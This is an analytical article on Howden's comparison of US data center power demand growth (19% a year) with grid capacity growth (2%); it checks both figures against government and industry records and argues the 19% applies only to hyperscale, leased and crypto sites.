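# Howden's comparison of US data center power demand, growing 19% a year, with grid capacity, growing 2% a year

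## What did Howden report, and what do its terms mean?

Data centers are buildings full of computers that store data, run online services and, increasingly, train and run artificial intelligence models. They draw electricity day and night, mostly from the grid, the network of power plants, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that also supplies homes and factories. In November 2026 the press reported a finding by Howden, an insurance broker, that power to US data centers has risen about 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has risen about 2% a year. These numbers are hard to interpret because "power" and "capacity" each have several meanings in the electricity business.

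### From Howden to the headlines

The best-known wording comes from the business magazine *Fortune*. In *A 'mismatch in timing'*, published on November 22, Arshad (2026) wrote that since 2000 "power to data centers has risen an average of 19% a year", compared with 2% for US grid capacity. The comparison came with two other figures: data centers took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025, and to stay at that share through 2030 they would have to get up to 58% of their power from off the grid, a level Howden considers unlikely.

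The 19% in Arshad's sentence is an average over roughly a quarter of a century, though *Fortune* wrote in its headline that demand "is growing" at that rate. The current pace can differ a good deal from the average. Grid power to US data centers rose 25% in 2025, to about 64.4 gigawatts, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026).

Arshad credited "an analysis by insurance broker Howden", but the link under those words leads to a trade publication, *Insurance Business*. Lisay's (2026) *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold* had reported Howden's finding there on November 12, ten days before *Fortune*. The "tenfold" is 19 divided by 2, or 9.5, rounded up. Lisay was writing for insurance brokers, and according to the summary above the article, power constraints add as much as 72 months to the time it takes to build a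 data center and leave gaps in insurance cover.

*Insurance Business* tagged Lisay's article with the words "Howden data center supercycle report". That is almost the title of a study the same publication had covered two months earlier. On September 15 Rosanes (2026), in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*, described Howden's *Insuring the Data Centre Supercycle*, a report that maps working US data centers against government records of severe weather. Its main finding was that 20 locations account for around 80% of the data center floor space that severe tornadoes and hailstorms hit over the past ten years. A second part dealt with war, after Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Artemis, a news site for investors in catastrophe risk, covered Howden's research the same day. There Willard (2026), in *Capital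 markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat risks*, also wrote about natural disasters. ("ILS" stands for insurance-linked securities, which pass insurers' losses on to investors.)

Power was at most a minor topic in the September coverage. Rosanes quoted Stuart Adam, head of natural resources at Howden US, as saying that developers often choose places with so much extreme weather for access to power and space. Still, the tag matches the title, so the 19% and 2% figures likely come from the same report or a later installment of it. Howden's figures have reached the public through press accounts.

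### Howden's interest in the subject

Howden is a large insurance broker. Brokers arrange cover between clients and the insurers who carry the risk, usually for a commission or fee. On its sales page, *Data centre insurance*, Howden calls itself a top-ten global broker and the third biggest source of business for Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market. It offers data centers policy limits of up to $5 billion. It lists a $1.6 billion insurance program for a very large data center in the southern United States among its recent work, but cautions that staff gained some of the listed experience at earlier employers.

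Analysts at S&P Global Ratings estimated that insurance related to data center construction could bring in $10 billion in premiums in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Offer a Potential $10 Billion Windfall for Insurers* (2026). They put annual premiums for aviation insurance worldwide at around $5 billion.

A shortage of grid power affects what insurance a broker can sell. If a data center opens late because the utility cannot supply it, the owner loses rent or revenue, and Howden offers cover for income lost to a delayed start. Ordinary policies of that kind generally pay only when physical damage caused the delay, which explains another of the tags on Lisay's article, "non-damage business interruption", meaning cover for income lost without physical damage. A developer who gives up waiting may turn to on-site generation, meaning power plants at or beside the data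 center that supply it directly. The turbines, fuel systems and batteries then need insurance too. Christian Kolbe, who heads construction claims at the insurer Allianz Commercial (2026), likewise considers the risks from power, cooling and batteries together.

Howden is a broker with insurance to sell, so it has some reason to prefer the comparison that makes the gap look widest. Comparing the growth rate of a young industry with that of a very large, old system has that effect. This does not make the numbers wrong, and Howden's doubts about its own 58% scenario count in its favor. *Fortune*'s other insurance source, Kathryn Burke, also works in the industry. She leads US energy and power growth at Marsh, a rival broker, and told the magazine that she expects 50% to 60% of data center projects to run late.

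### Who spoke of a "mismatch in timing"

The phrase at the head of *Fortune*'s November article comes from Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, not from Howden. Gramlich used it in an interview the magazine published on September 3, 2026. In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported Gramlich's view that technology companies are famous for moving fast while utilities "notoriously move very slowly". Utilities have to make sure that thousands of connected parts will work together, and the studies can take years.

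That interview does not mention Howden and appeared ten weeks before Lisay reported the growth figures, so Gramlich was not commenting on them. Arshad credits the phrase correctly in the body of the November article and links to the earlier one. But the headline puts the phrase directly before the 19% and 2% figures without attribution, so anyone who reads only the headline will take it for Howden's verdict.

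Others in the business describe the same gap in nearly the same words. Marsh's *Powering the data surge* describes a "timeline mismatch" between the 12 to 18 months it takes to build a data center and the five to seven years that the grid upgrades it needs often take.

Those are lead times, the years between asking for something and getting it. Howden's figures are growth rates, which can't be worked out from lead times, or vice versa. A grid can grow quickly even if each upgrade takes six years, as long as its owners start many upgrades at once. If nobody needs more power, a grid will hardly grow even if it could expand within months, and Gramlich told Osmonbekov that US power demand had grown little for about 25 years.

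Gramlich does not expect blackouts to be the main result of the mismatch, because utilities generally refuse to connect customers they cannot reliably serve. Instead, data centers face delays in getting a grid connection, which involves the studies, contracts and equipment that let a large customer draw power. Some will wait years for full service. Others will accept a flexible connection, which they can get sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is strained.

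### Power demand and electricity use

A data center's power demand is the rate at which it draws electricity at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or, for very large sites and whole countries, gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Its electricity use is the energy it draws over a period, usually a year, measured for large users in terawatt-hours (TWh, one million megawatt-hours). Power demand is to electricity use as a car's speed is to the distance it travels.

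A site that draws 100 MW for all 8,760 hours of the year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.876 TWh. Real sites rarely run at full power all year. A site that peaks at 100 MW but averages 60 MW uses about 0.53 TWh. Grid planners care about the peak because the utility must be able to deliver 100 MW at the busiest hour. The amount of fuel power plants burn depends mostly on the annual total.

Osmonbekov equates one gigawatt with the needs of 750,000 US homes, an average of 1.33 kilowatts per home, or about 11,700 kilowatt-hours a year. A home draws several times as much on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning on. At the average rate, the 100 MW site uses as much power as 75,000 homes.

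Press coverage mixes figures for grid capacity with figures for electricity use. Arshad writes of "power to data centers" in one sentence and of data center "power use" in the next, then cites a projection by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded research center, that data centers could use as much as 12% of US electricity by 2028, up from 1.9% in 2018. Those percentages are shares of electricity use, but the 5% that data centers took in 2025 is a share of grid capacity, so it should not be read as a point on the trend from 1.9% to 12%.

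Data centers' power demand as a share of power plant capacity can differ widely from their share of the electricity generated in the same year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that their power demand equals 5% of the rated output of all power plants, that they draw 60% of that demand on average, and that the plants produce 40% of their rated output on average. Ignoring losses on the wires, the data centers then use 5% × 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5%, of the electricity. The share of electricity would realistically be the larger one, because data centers run more steadily than power plants do as a group. Some plants run only at busy hours, and others depend on sun or wind.

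### Nameplate and firm capacity

Capacity is similarly ambiguous. Nameplate capacity is the total maximum output that power plants are rated for, in gigawatts. Firm capacity is the part of it that planners count on when need is highest. A gas plant with a nameplate capacity of 100 MW might count for 90 MW, because it might be out of order that day. A solar farm with the same rating might count for 30 MW if need is highest late on a summer afternoon, and for almost nothing if it is highest on a winter evening.

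Firm capacity has to cover peak demand, the highest combined power demand of all customers. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, expects summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 GW over ten years, Osmonbekov reports. New plants with 224 GW of nameplate capacity would not be enough unless planners could count on every megawatt.

The choice of measure can change a growth rate or even reverse its sign. Suppose a utility replaces a 100 MW coal plant, of which it counted on 90 MW, with 200 MW of solar, of which it counts on 60 MW. Its nameplate capacity doubles, but its firm capacity falls by a third. Press accounts of Howden's work use only the phrase "grid capacity", so it is unclear which of the two grew by 2% a year. The phrase could even refer to power lines and substations, which limit how much electricity reaches a given place however many power plants there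 are.

### What "19% a year" means

Growth figures over long periods are usually compound annual growth rates. Such a rate is the constant yearly rate that would carry a quantity from its first value to its last:

$$r = \left(\frac{V_{\text{last}}}{V_{\text{first}}}\right)^{1/n} - 1$$

A quantity that doubles in four years has a compound annual growth rate of 2^(1/4) − 1, or 18.9%, so Howden's 19% means that US data center power demand doubles about every four years. At 2% a year, grid capacity takes 35 years to double. If both rates cover 2000 to 2025, data center power demand grew about 77-fold over that period while grid capacity grew 1.64-fold.

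*Fortune*'s phrase "an average of 19% a year" could also mean the ordinary mean of the yearly growth rates, which is always higher than the compound rate when growth is uneven. For example, a quantity that rises 50% in one year and falls 10% in the next has a mean growth rate of 20%, but it ends only 35% above where it started, which is a compound rate of 16.2%. Howden probably used the compound rate, which is the standard choice for a period this long.

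Because of rounding, the 2% could stand for anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, and the 19% for anything from 18.5% to 19.5%. The true ratio of demand growth to capacity growth therefore lies somewhere between 7.4 and 13, and most of that range comes from rounding the capacity figure.

The compound rate also depends only on the first and last values, so an error in either one changes the result. If data centers in 2000 drew twice as much power as Howden assumed, the increase would be about 39-fold instead of 77-fold, and the annual growth rate would be 15.7% instead of 19%.

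## Where does the 19% come from, and does it fit other records?

Howden drew on the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics office, and S&P Global, a financial data company. This comes from ServerNews' *Энергопотребление ЦОД в США растёт в 10 раз быстрее, чем мощности электросетей* (2026), a Russian summary of a November 11 article on the British technology site The Register. The summary also reports that data centers accounted for 0.1% of US grid capacity at the start of the period, in 2000, and about 5% at the end, in 2025.

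Those shares are enough to reconstruct the 19%. The data center share grew 50-fold, and grid capacity itself grew 1.64-fold at 2% a year, so power demand grew by the product of the two:

$$\frac{5\%}{0.1\%}\times 1.02^{25} \approx 50 \times 1.64 = 82, \qquad 82^{1/25} - 1 \approx 19.3\%$$

The figures fit a compound rate that starts in 2000, but only loosely, because the shares are rounded. Any share from 0.05% to 0.15% in 2000 would round to 0.1%. The 5% is also rounded, so the growth rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 23%.

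Press accounts do not name the S&P Global series, its unit or the kinds of data centers it covers. The most likely source is 451 Research, the part of S&P Global that tracks data centers. Rosanes reported that Howden used 451 Research's data elsewhere in its study to estimate that data centers in the 20 most storm-struck locations bring in roughly $16 billion a year. The sizes also match, since 451 Research's figure for 2025, 64.4 GW, is 5% of about 1,290 GW, a plausible total for all US power plants.

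If this inference is right, the 19% is the annual growth rate of power demand in gigawatts. Dividing 64.4 GW by the 77-fold growth since 2000 gives a starting value of about 0.83 GW in 2000, which is the weak point.

### Seventy-seven-fold growth and the government record

The longest independent record is of electricity use. In its *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (2007), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that US data centers used about 28 TWh in 2000 and 61 TWh in 2006. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later produced its own estimates in two main studies. The newer one, the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* by Shehabi and colleagues, covers 2014 to 2023.

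| Year | Electricity use (TWh) | Source | Compound annual growth from that year to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 28 | EPA | 8.3% |
| 2006 | 61 | EPA | 6.4% |
| 2014 | 58 | Lawrence Berkeley | 13.1% |
| 2018 | 76 | Lawrence Berkeley | 18.3% |
| 2023 | 176 | Lawrence Berkeley | – |

Data center electricity use grew about sixfold in 23 years, from 28 TWh to Lawrence Berkeley's figure of 176 TWh for 2023. At 19% a year, it would have grown 55-fold by 2023 and 77-fold by 2025, to almost 2,200 TWh. The 176 TWh was 4.4% of US electricity use in 2023, which puts the national total at 4,000 TWh. Data centers would therefore now be using more than half of the country's electricity, and nobody believes they use anything close to that.

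If data centers' electricity use had grown 19% a year to reach 176 TWh in 2023, it would have been only about 3.2 TWh in 2000, roughly a ninth of the EPA's estimate.

The last column of the table shows how much a growth rate depends on its starting year. Electricity use grew 18.3% a year measured from 2018, 13.1% from 2014 and 8.3% from 2000. The rate from 2018 is close to Howden's 19%, but it covers five years of an AI boom, whereas Howden's covers a quarter of a century.

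The rate from 2006 is lower still, at 6.4%, because it leaves out the years from 2000 to 2006, when electricity use rose about 14% a year, and keeps the slow years that followed. Use grew quickly until about 2006, then slowed, barely changed for much of the 2010s, and grew quickly again after 2017, so a single average for the whole period describes hardly any part of it.

The apparent fall from 61 TWh in 2006 to 58 TWh in 2014 is probably not real, because the two estimates come from different models with different assumptions. Lawrence Berkeley's 2016 *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated 2014 use at 70 TWh, which the laboratory later revised to 58 TWh. If the 2014 value were 70 TWh, annual growth from 2014 to 2023 would be 10.8% instead of 13.1%.

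### How researchers estimate the electricity use of data centers

No agency reads a national meter for data centers. Utilities report their sales by broad classes of customer, and most data centers fall into the commercial class together with shops, offices and hospitals. A server room inside a bank's headquarters does not even have a bill of its own. Researchers therefore start from the equipment and work upwards:

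$$E = \text{PUE} \times \sum_i N_i \, P_i \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours}$$

*N* is the number of machines of each type in service, and *P* is the average power each one draws. The types include several classes of servers, storage drives and network equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of all the electricity a building uses to the part that reaches the computers. At a PUE of 2, cooling, lighting and losses in power equipment take as much electricity as the computers.

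The number of servers comes mostly from market research firms, which track how many manufacturers ship each year. Researchers add up the shipments of recent years and subtract the servers that owners have probably retired. Assuming that servers last five years on average instead of four raises the estimate of how many are in service by about a quarter.

The power each machine uses is harder to estimate. The rating on a server's label is a maximum, and most servers draw far less. But even an idle server draws a large part of its full power, so researchers need to know how busy the machines are and how their power use changes with workload.

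The EPA based its figure for 2000 on a calculation by Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Lawrence Berkeley and Stanford. In *Estimating Total Power Consumption by Servers in the U.S. and the World* (2007), Koomey counted about 5.6 million US servers in 2000. They drew an average of about 235 watts each, or 1.3 GW together, which comes to 11.6 TWh over the year. Koomey doubled this to include cooling and other overhead, for a total of about 23 TWh. The EPA's 28 TWh also includes storage and network equipment.

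The servers alone, without cooling, drew more than the 0.83 GW that Howden's growth rate implies for all data centers in 2000. The EPA's 28 TWh is an average draw of 3.2 GW over the year, nearly four times Howden's implied figure.

The EPA's figure was probably not far enough off for the true value to be 0.83 GW. Koomey would have had to overcount the servers, or overstate their power, by a factor of four, even though server makers knew how many machines they had sold and engineers had measured how much power the common models drew. Estimates of this kind do carry large errors, but Lawrence Berkeley's revision from 70 to 58 TWh was a correction of 17%.

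Another estimate supports the most recent figures in the record. The International Energy Agency, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that compiles energy statistics, estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that US data centers used about 180 TWh in 2024. That is only slightly above Lawrence Berkeley's estimate for 2023, so the two models do not agree exactly. Ending the record with the agency's figure would still give growth of about 8% a year since 2000.

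### Why electricity use stood nearly still in the 2010s

According to Lawrence Berkeley's 2016 study, data center electricity use rose by almost 90% between 2000 and 2005, by 24% between 2005 and 2010, and by only about 4% between 2010 and 2014. The 2024 study found that use stayed near 60 TWh until 2016. Americans took up smartphones, streaming video and cloud storage in those years, so demand for computing grew.

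One reason is that server shipments grew more slowly. Their growth fell from 15% a year in the early 2000s to 5% a year in the second half of the decade, partly because of the recession, and to about 3% after 2010. Owners were also getting more work out of each machine. With virtualization, software splits one physical server into several virtual ones, so a company can replace five mostly idle machines with one busy one. That machine draws more power than any of the five did, but much less than all of them together.

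Manufacturers also improved the hardware. Newer servers drew much less power when idle, and each storage drive held more data. Cooling improved the most at the largest sites. The EPA had assumed a PUE of 2.0 for the typical data center of 2006, while the best large sites of the 2010s got close to 1.1. Moving a computer that draws 1 kW from a building with a PUE of 2.0 to one with a PUE of 1.1 cuts the total draw from 2 kW to about 1.1 kW.

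Much of the world's computing moved to cloud data centers between 2010 and 2018. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) found that the world's data centers ran about 550% more workloads in 2018 than in 2010 but used only 6% more energy. In 2010, nearly four fifths of workloads ran in traditional data centers, many of them small rooms that companies operated for themselves. By 2018, cloud data centers handled 89% of workloads.

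This period is hard to reconcile with steady growth of 19% a year, which would have multiplied demand 2.8 times between 2010 and 2016. The EPA had also projected in 2007 that use would pass 100 TWh by 2011 if the trends of the time continued, but they did not.

Growth returned in 2017, as the number of servers in use began to rise again and data centers installed more servers with graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that those servers used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. That rise accounts for roughly 40% of the increase in data centers' total electricity use from 2018 to 2023, before counting the cooling these machines need. Ordinary servers and other equipment made up the rest.

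### 451 Research's gigawatts

451 Research's series, by contrast, measures the grid power that utilities supply to hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining data centers. Hyperscale sites are the very large ones that companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their own services. Leased sites are buildings whose owners rent space and power to other companies. Operators of crypto-mining sites earn digital currency by running huge numbers of calculations.

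The total of 64.4 GW in 2025 was 25% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 51.5 GW in 2024. S&P Global reported that the total had nearly tripled since 2020, which implies around 22 GW in 2020 and average growth of 23% or 24% a year since then. The 2025 total also exceeded 451 Research's forecast from June 2025, which was that data centers would need 58 GW by the end of that year for computers, cooling, lighting and everything else.

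These gigawatt figures cannot be average draw. If the sites had drawn 64.4 GW in every hour of 2025, they would have used 564 TWh, about three times the International Energy Agency's estimate for 2024. Part of the difference comes from crypto mining, which estimates based on server shipments mostly miss because mining machines are not ordinary servers. The EIA has estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity in 2023, or up to about 90 TWh, which still leaves a large difference. The series probably counts the sites' peak demand or the power their utilities have agreed to supply.

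Lawrence Berkeley's 2024 report includes a method for converting electricity use into power demand, so its figures can be compared with 451 Research's. For its forecasts, the laboratory assumed that data centers on average use half of the power they could draw. On that assumption, its 176 TWh for 2023 corresponds to 40 GW. 451 Research's total for 2023 would have been about 41 GW if it grew in 2024 by the same 25% as in 2025. The laboratory's 76 TWh for 2018 converts to about 17 GW, which fits 451 Research's 22 GW two years later.

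The records agree fairly well from about 2018 on, despite their different methods and coverage. Nearly all of the disagreement is about earlier years. Power demand would have had to grow about 18% a year to get from Howden's implied 0.83 GW in 2000 to 22 GW in 2020, but in the government record, electricity use grew less than 6% a year between 2000 and 2018.

### What could explain the gap

Howden may have counted capacity, while the government counted electricity use. The match with 451 Research's gigawatts makes this likely, but it is an inference, and the difference in measures cannot explain the gap by itself. Howden's growth rate implies 0.83 GW of capacity in 2000, enough to use at most 7.3 TWh in a year. The same buildings would have had to run at almost four times their maximum power to use the EPA's 28 TWh. Treating Howden's figure as capacity widens the gap, because capacity is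 always larger than the average draw. At half of full power, using 28 TWh in 2000 would take 6.4 GW of capacity, nearly eight times what Howden's growth rate implies.

A narrower set of facilities explains the gap much better, though this too is an inference, based on what 451 Research says it counts. Its series covers hyperscale, leased and cryptocurrency mining sites. In 2000, only the leased sites existed, since today's hyperscale sites had not been built and Bitcoin did not launch until 2009. The EPA counted servers wherever they stood, including the closets and basement rooms where companies kept most of them at the time, so a series that leaves those rooms out starts much lower.

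If the 19% covers only leased and hyperscale data centers, it would combine new demand with demand that moved there from other buildings. If a company closes a server room that draws 500 kilowatts and does the same work in a leased data center using 300, measured demand rises by 300 kilowatts even though demand on the grid falls by 200. Across the country, the move to the cloud in the 2010s could have produced fast growth in 451 Research's categories while total electricity use barely changed.

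Recent figures also depend heavily on which facilities are counted. *So much for green AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a Harvard study that found that just 403 data centers use more electricity than all of Michigan. Michigan's utilities sell roughly 100 TWh a year, so these very large sites would account for more than half of Lawrence Berkeley's national total for 2023. Truthdig's *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest* (2026), first published by Grist, also counts only hyperscale sites. They use nearly 25% of the electricity sold in Oregon and at least 10% in three or more other states. The article puts their national share at 2%, less than half of the 4.4% that Lawrence Berkeley found for all data centers in 2023. Because the two figures cover different facilities, they don't show that data centers' share of US electricity has fallen since 2023.

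The way Howden put its series together could have lowered the starting value further. S&P Global's *US Datacenter and Energy Report* page advertises a 451 Research database that includes the capacity of more than 11,500 leased and hyperscale sites worldwide. If Howden estimated past demand by adding up the capacity of today's sites by opening year, it missed every data center that has closed since 2000. Many early ones closed because the dot-com crash bankrupted several of the companies that had built them. There is no direct evidence that Howden worked this way, but it would be an easy mistake to make with this kind of database.

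Two other explanations for the 19% look weak. Howden need not have used the ordinary mean of the yearly growth rates, because the shares of 0.1% and 5% already produce a compound rate of 19.3%. A later starting year would also raise the rate, as the government figures from 2018 show, but Arshad and ServerNews both give 2000 as the start, and the 0.1% share is for that year.

The 19% is therefore probably correct for the fastest-growing part of the industry, but an estimate for all data centers needs a different starting value. Growth from the EPA's 3.2 GW of average draw in 2000 to 451 Research's 64.4 GW in 2025 is 12.7% a year. This is too high, because the first figure is an average and the second is close to a maximum. If data centers in 2000 also used half of the power they could draw, the starting value is 6.4 GW and growth is 9.7% a year.

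Both results leave out the server rooms that companies still ran for themselves in 2025. Adding 5 GW for them, a figure invented for illustration, would raise the lower rate only from 9.7% to about 10%. A reasonable estimate is therefore that power demand from all US data centers has grown about 10% a year since 2000. At that rate it doubles roughly every seven years, compared with every four at 19%.

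## What does the 2% measure, and has the grid really grown so slowly?

The 2% figure is much better supported than the 19%. Press accounts don't define "grid capacity", but the EIA, one of Howden's two data sources, has long recorded how much electricity US power plants can produce, and that capacity has grown by almost exactly 2% a year.

### Power plant capacity since 2000

US power plants had a combined capacity of 811.7 GW at the end of 2000 and 1,279.2 GW at the end of 2025, according to the EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026). The compound annual growth rate is

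$$\left(\frac{1{,}279.2}{811.7}\right)^{1/25} - 1 \approx 1.8\%$$

These totals are for net summer capacity, the most that plants can send to the grid in summer after running their own pumps and fans. It is lower than nameplate capacity, partly because gas turbines produce less in hot weather. The EIA's *Existing Capacity by Producer Type, 2024* lists 1,325 GW of nameplate capacity and 1,230 GW of net summer capacity, a difference of about 8%.

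Nameplate capacity must have grown at nearly the same rate. Its growth would round to 1% instead of 2% only if the nameplate total in 2000 was at least 927 GW, or 14% above net summer capacity, and nothing suggests that the difference was that large. Its growth also can't have been much above 2.1%, because nameplate capacity is normally higher than net summer capacity.

Howden's other figures fit the same record of US power plant capacity. 451 Research's figure of 64.4 GW for data center demand in 2025 is 5.0% of 1,279 GW, and the 0.83 GW that 19% annual growth implies for 2000 is 0.10% of 811.7 GW. ServerNews reported these same two shares, so Howden almost certainly compared data centers with the total capacity of US power plants. If so, the 2% leaves out power lines and substations.

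The total also leaves out small solar systems, mostly on roofs, which came to about 53 GW in 2024. Including them would raise the growth rate slightly, to about 2.0%. The total does include large batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. Without the 42.8 GW of batteries in service at the end of 2025, capacity grew 1.7% a year.

### Other measures of growth

Howden could have chosen several other measures, and most of them grew more slowly.

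| Measure | 2000 | 2025 | Growth per year | 19% divided by that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net summer capacity | 812 GW | 1,279 GW | 1.8% | 10 |
| Firm capacity (rough estimate) | 810 GW | 1,030 GW | 1.0% | 20 |
| Electricity generated | 3,802 TWh | 4,430 TWh | 0.6% | 31 |
| Summer peak demand | 678 GW | 759 GW | about 0.5% | about 40 |

The record 2025 generation figure comes from the EIA, as reported by Enerdata, an energy research firm. Generation grew only a third as fast as capacity because the average plant now runs less. In 2000, US plants produced about 53% of what they could have at full output all year, and by 2025 that share had fallen to about 40%. Solar and wind farms seldom run at full output, so a grid that relies more on them needs more capacity to generate the same amount of electricity.

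The two figures for peak demand are calculated differently. The 2000 figure adds together each region's peak demand in the contiguous United States, as reported to NERC, the reliability organization. The 2025 figure is demand across the contiguous United States in its single highest hour, on July 29. Regions don't all peak in the same hour, so the first method gives a higher total, and growth was probably slightly faster than the table shows.

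Replacing the 2% with the growth rate of generation or peak demand would make the headline more dramatic but misleading, because both reflect how much electricity customers used. Slow growth in either may only mean that customers wanted little additional electricity.

New high-voltage lines are a better measure of how well the grid can move power to new customers. Gramlich's firm, Grid Strategies, counted them in *Fewer New Miles* (2024), a report for Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, which campaigns for more transmission. From 2010 to 2014, US companies completed an average of 1,700 miles a year of lines rated at 345 kilovolts or more. The average fell to 925 miles from 2015 to 2019 and to 350 miles from 2020 to 2023. Companies completed only about 55 miles in 2023.

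An extra 350 miles a year would be 2% growth for a network of 17,500 miles. The US network at those voltages is several times longer, so new lines added well under 1% a year in the early 2020s. But mileage doesn't capture every improvement. A utility can carry much more power along the same route by hanging better wires on existing towers or replacing a line with one of higher voltage.

### Why firm capacity has hardly grown

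Total capacity grew by 301 GW between 2005 and 2025, and wind and solar together grew by 300 GW. The rest of the fleet stayed about the same size, but its mix changed a lot. Coal capacity fell by 144 GW and oil by 30 GW, gas rose by 129 GW, and nuclear and hydroelectric capacity barely changed.

US capacity excluding wind, solar and batteries fell from 969 GW in 2005 to 927 GW in 2025, and batteries make up the difference almost exactly. This supports a claim in *The Great Power Up*, an article by the law firm Foley & Lardner, that the country has added almost no net dispatchable capacity (capacity that operators can turn on when they need it) in two decades.

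Wind and solar farms do add firm capacity, but much less than their ratings suggest. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and in Washington, D.C., works out how much by simulation. Its territory includes northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centers in the world. PJM runs its grid through many years of possible weather and plant breakdowns, hour by hour, and adds up the electricity it would expect to fall short. It then adds a small amount of one type of plant and runs the simulation again, and does the same with an imaginary plant that never fails:

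$$\text{credit} = \frac{\text{shortfall avoided by 1 MW of the real plant}}{\text{shortfall avoided by 1 MW of a perfect plant}}$$

If a megawatt of solar avoids 11% as much shortfall as a megawatt from the perfect plant, PJM counts 100 MW of solar as 11 MW. Engineers call this ratio the effective load carrying capability.

PJM's credits for June 2026 to May 2027 show what can happen when a coal plant closes. Suppose its owner retires 1,000 MW of coal and developers build 2,300 MW of solar, wind and batteries in the same region.

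| Change | Capacity | PJM's credit | Firm capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plant retired | −1,000 MW | 83% | −830 MW |
| Solar panels that follow the sun | +1,500 MW | 11% | +165 MW |
| Onshore wind | +500 MW | 41% | +205 MW |
| Four-hour batteries | +300 MW | 50% | +150 MW |
| Net change | +1,300 MW | – | −310 MW |

In a count like Howden's, this region's grid capacity has grown by 1,300 MW, but PJM's planners can rely on 310 MW less than before. To replace the coal plant's firm capacity with solar alone, developers would have to build about 7,500 MW.

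Solar gets so little credit because most of the shortage risk in PJM's simulations comes on winter mornings and evenings, when heating demand is high and the sun is low or down. The credit also falls as more solar is built, since each new farm helps in the same sunny hours. Gas plants get only partial credit too, 74% for efficient combined-cycle plants and 60% for simple turbines that burn only gas, because severe cold can stop many of them at once, as it did in December 2022.

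The national estimate of firm capacity in the earlier table uses PJM's credits for wind, solar and batteries, and counts every other plant in full. Counting the other plants at 80%, to allow for breakdowns, raises the growth rate since 2000 only from 1.0% to 1.1% a year. Roughly 70% of the growth since 2000 came in the first five years. Since 2005, firm capacity has grown 0.3% or 0.4% a year, depending on whether the other plants are counted in full or at 80%, compared with 1.4% for total capacity.

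This method is crude because PJM's credits are for the next plant built in its own region. The first solar farms on a grid deserve more credit than the latest ones, and much of the country's solar capacity is in places with more sun and milder winters than PJM's region. A solar credit of 50% everywhere would put growth since 2000 at about 1.2% a year. NERC's totals would not cleanly measure the grid's growth either, because regional planners have changed their rules for crediting plants since 2000.

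### Slow growth in a period of flat demand

Utilities and grid operators plan by forecasting peak demand, adding a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, and comparing the result with their firm capacity. If the forecast peak is 100 GW and the reserve is 15%, they need 115 GW. A region that already has 116 GW has little reason to build more, and state regulators may refuse to let a utility charge customers for an unneeded plant.

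Demand grew little for much of the period that Howden covers, so planners had little reason to build. A chart in the trade magazine Decarbonisation Technology (2026), based on EIA data, divides US demand growth since 1990 into three periods. Capacity growth followed a similar pattern.

| Period | Growth in electricity demand per year | Growth in net summer capacity per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2005 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
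| 2005–2020 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 2020 onward | 1.7% (to 2026, partly forecast) | 2.8% (to 2025) |

Capacity kept growing after 2005 even though demand did not, because developers were building wind and solar farms while owners closed coal plants. Tax credits, state requirements for renewable energy and falling costs encouraged the developers. Some of the 2% therefore comes from replacing coal plants with wind and solar farms, which produce less electricity per gigawatt, rather than from customers needing more power.

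Gramlich's remark about 25 years of little demand growth, which Arshad repeats, fairly describes the whole period, when generation grew 0.6% a year. Generation nearly stopped growing for only part of that time, from about 2005 to 2020.

US customers other than data centers used about as much electricity in 2023 as in 2016. Total US electricity sales rose by 112 TWh over those seven years, from 3,762 to 3,874 TWh, according to the EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026). In the same period, Lawrence Berkeley's estimate of data center electricity use rose by 116 TWh, from about 60 to 176 TWh.

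The match is partly coincidence, since household sales fell 4% between 2022 and 2023, probably because of milder weather. But the commercial class, which contains most data centers, shows the same pattern. Its sales rose by only 41 TWh from 2016 to 2023, so shops, offices and other commercial customers must have cut their use by about 75 TWh. Likely reasons include more efficient lighting, cooling and office equipment, and offices that emptied during the pandemic and never fully refilled.

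The grid can grow faster than 2% a year, since capacity grew at that rate when few people needed more of it. The EIA's record has several faster periods, including 1950 to 1970, when capacity grew 8.2% a year, from 69 to 336 GW. The grid was much smaller then, so adding an average of 13 GW a year was enough to produce that rate. Companies also faced fewer environmental reviews and could often build plants and lines without years of hearings.

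The early 2000s are a closer comparison. Capacity grew 3.8% a year from 2000 to 2005, as developers added a net 164 GW of gas plants. Many of the developers were independent companies hoping to sell power on the new wholesale markets. Demand fell short of their expectations, and according to Foley & Lardner, the boom collapsed after the Enron scandal and other financial failures scared off investors. Howden's 25-year average therefore combines a boom, a long lull and a second boom that is still going on.

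The historical record shows that the 2% isn't a limit, but it doesn't prove that utilities could repeat 3.8% at will, let alone 8%. Gramlich thinks they lost practice at building during the lull, and the fast rate for solar farms is weak evidence of how fast anyone can build gas plants or long transmission lines.

### What builders added in 2025 and plan for 2026

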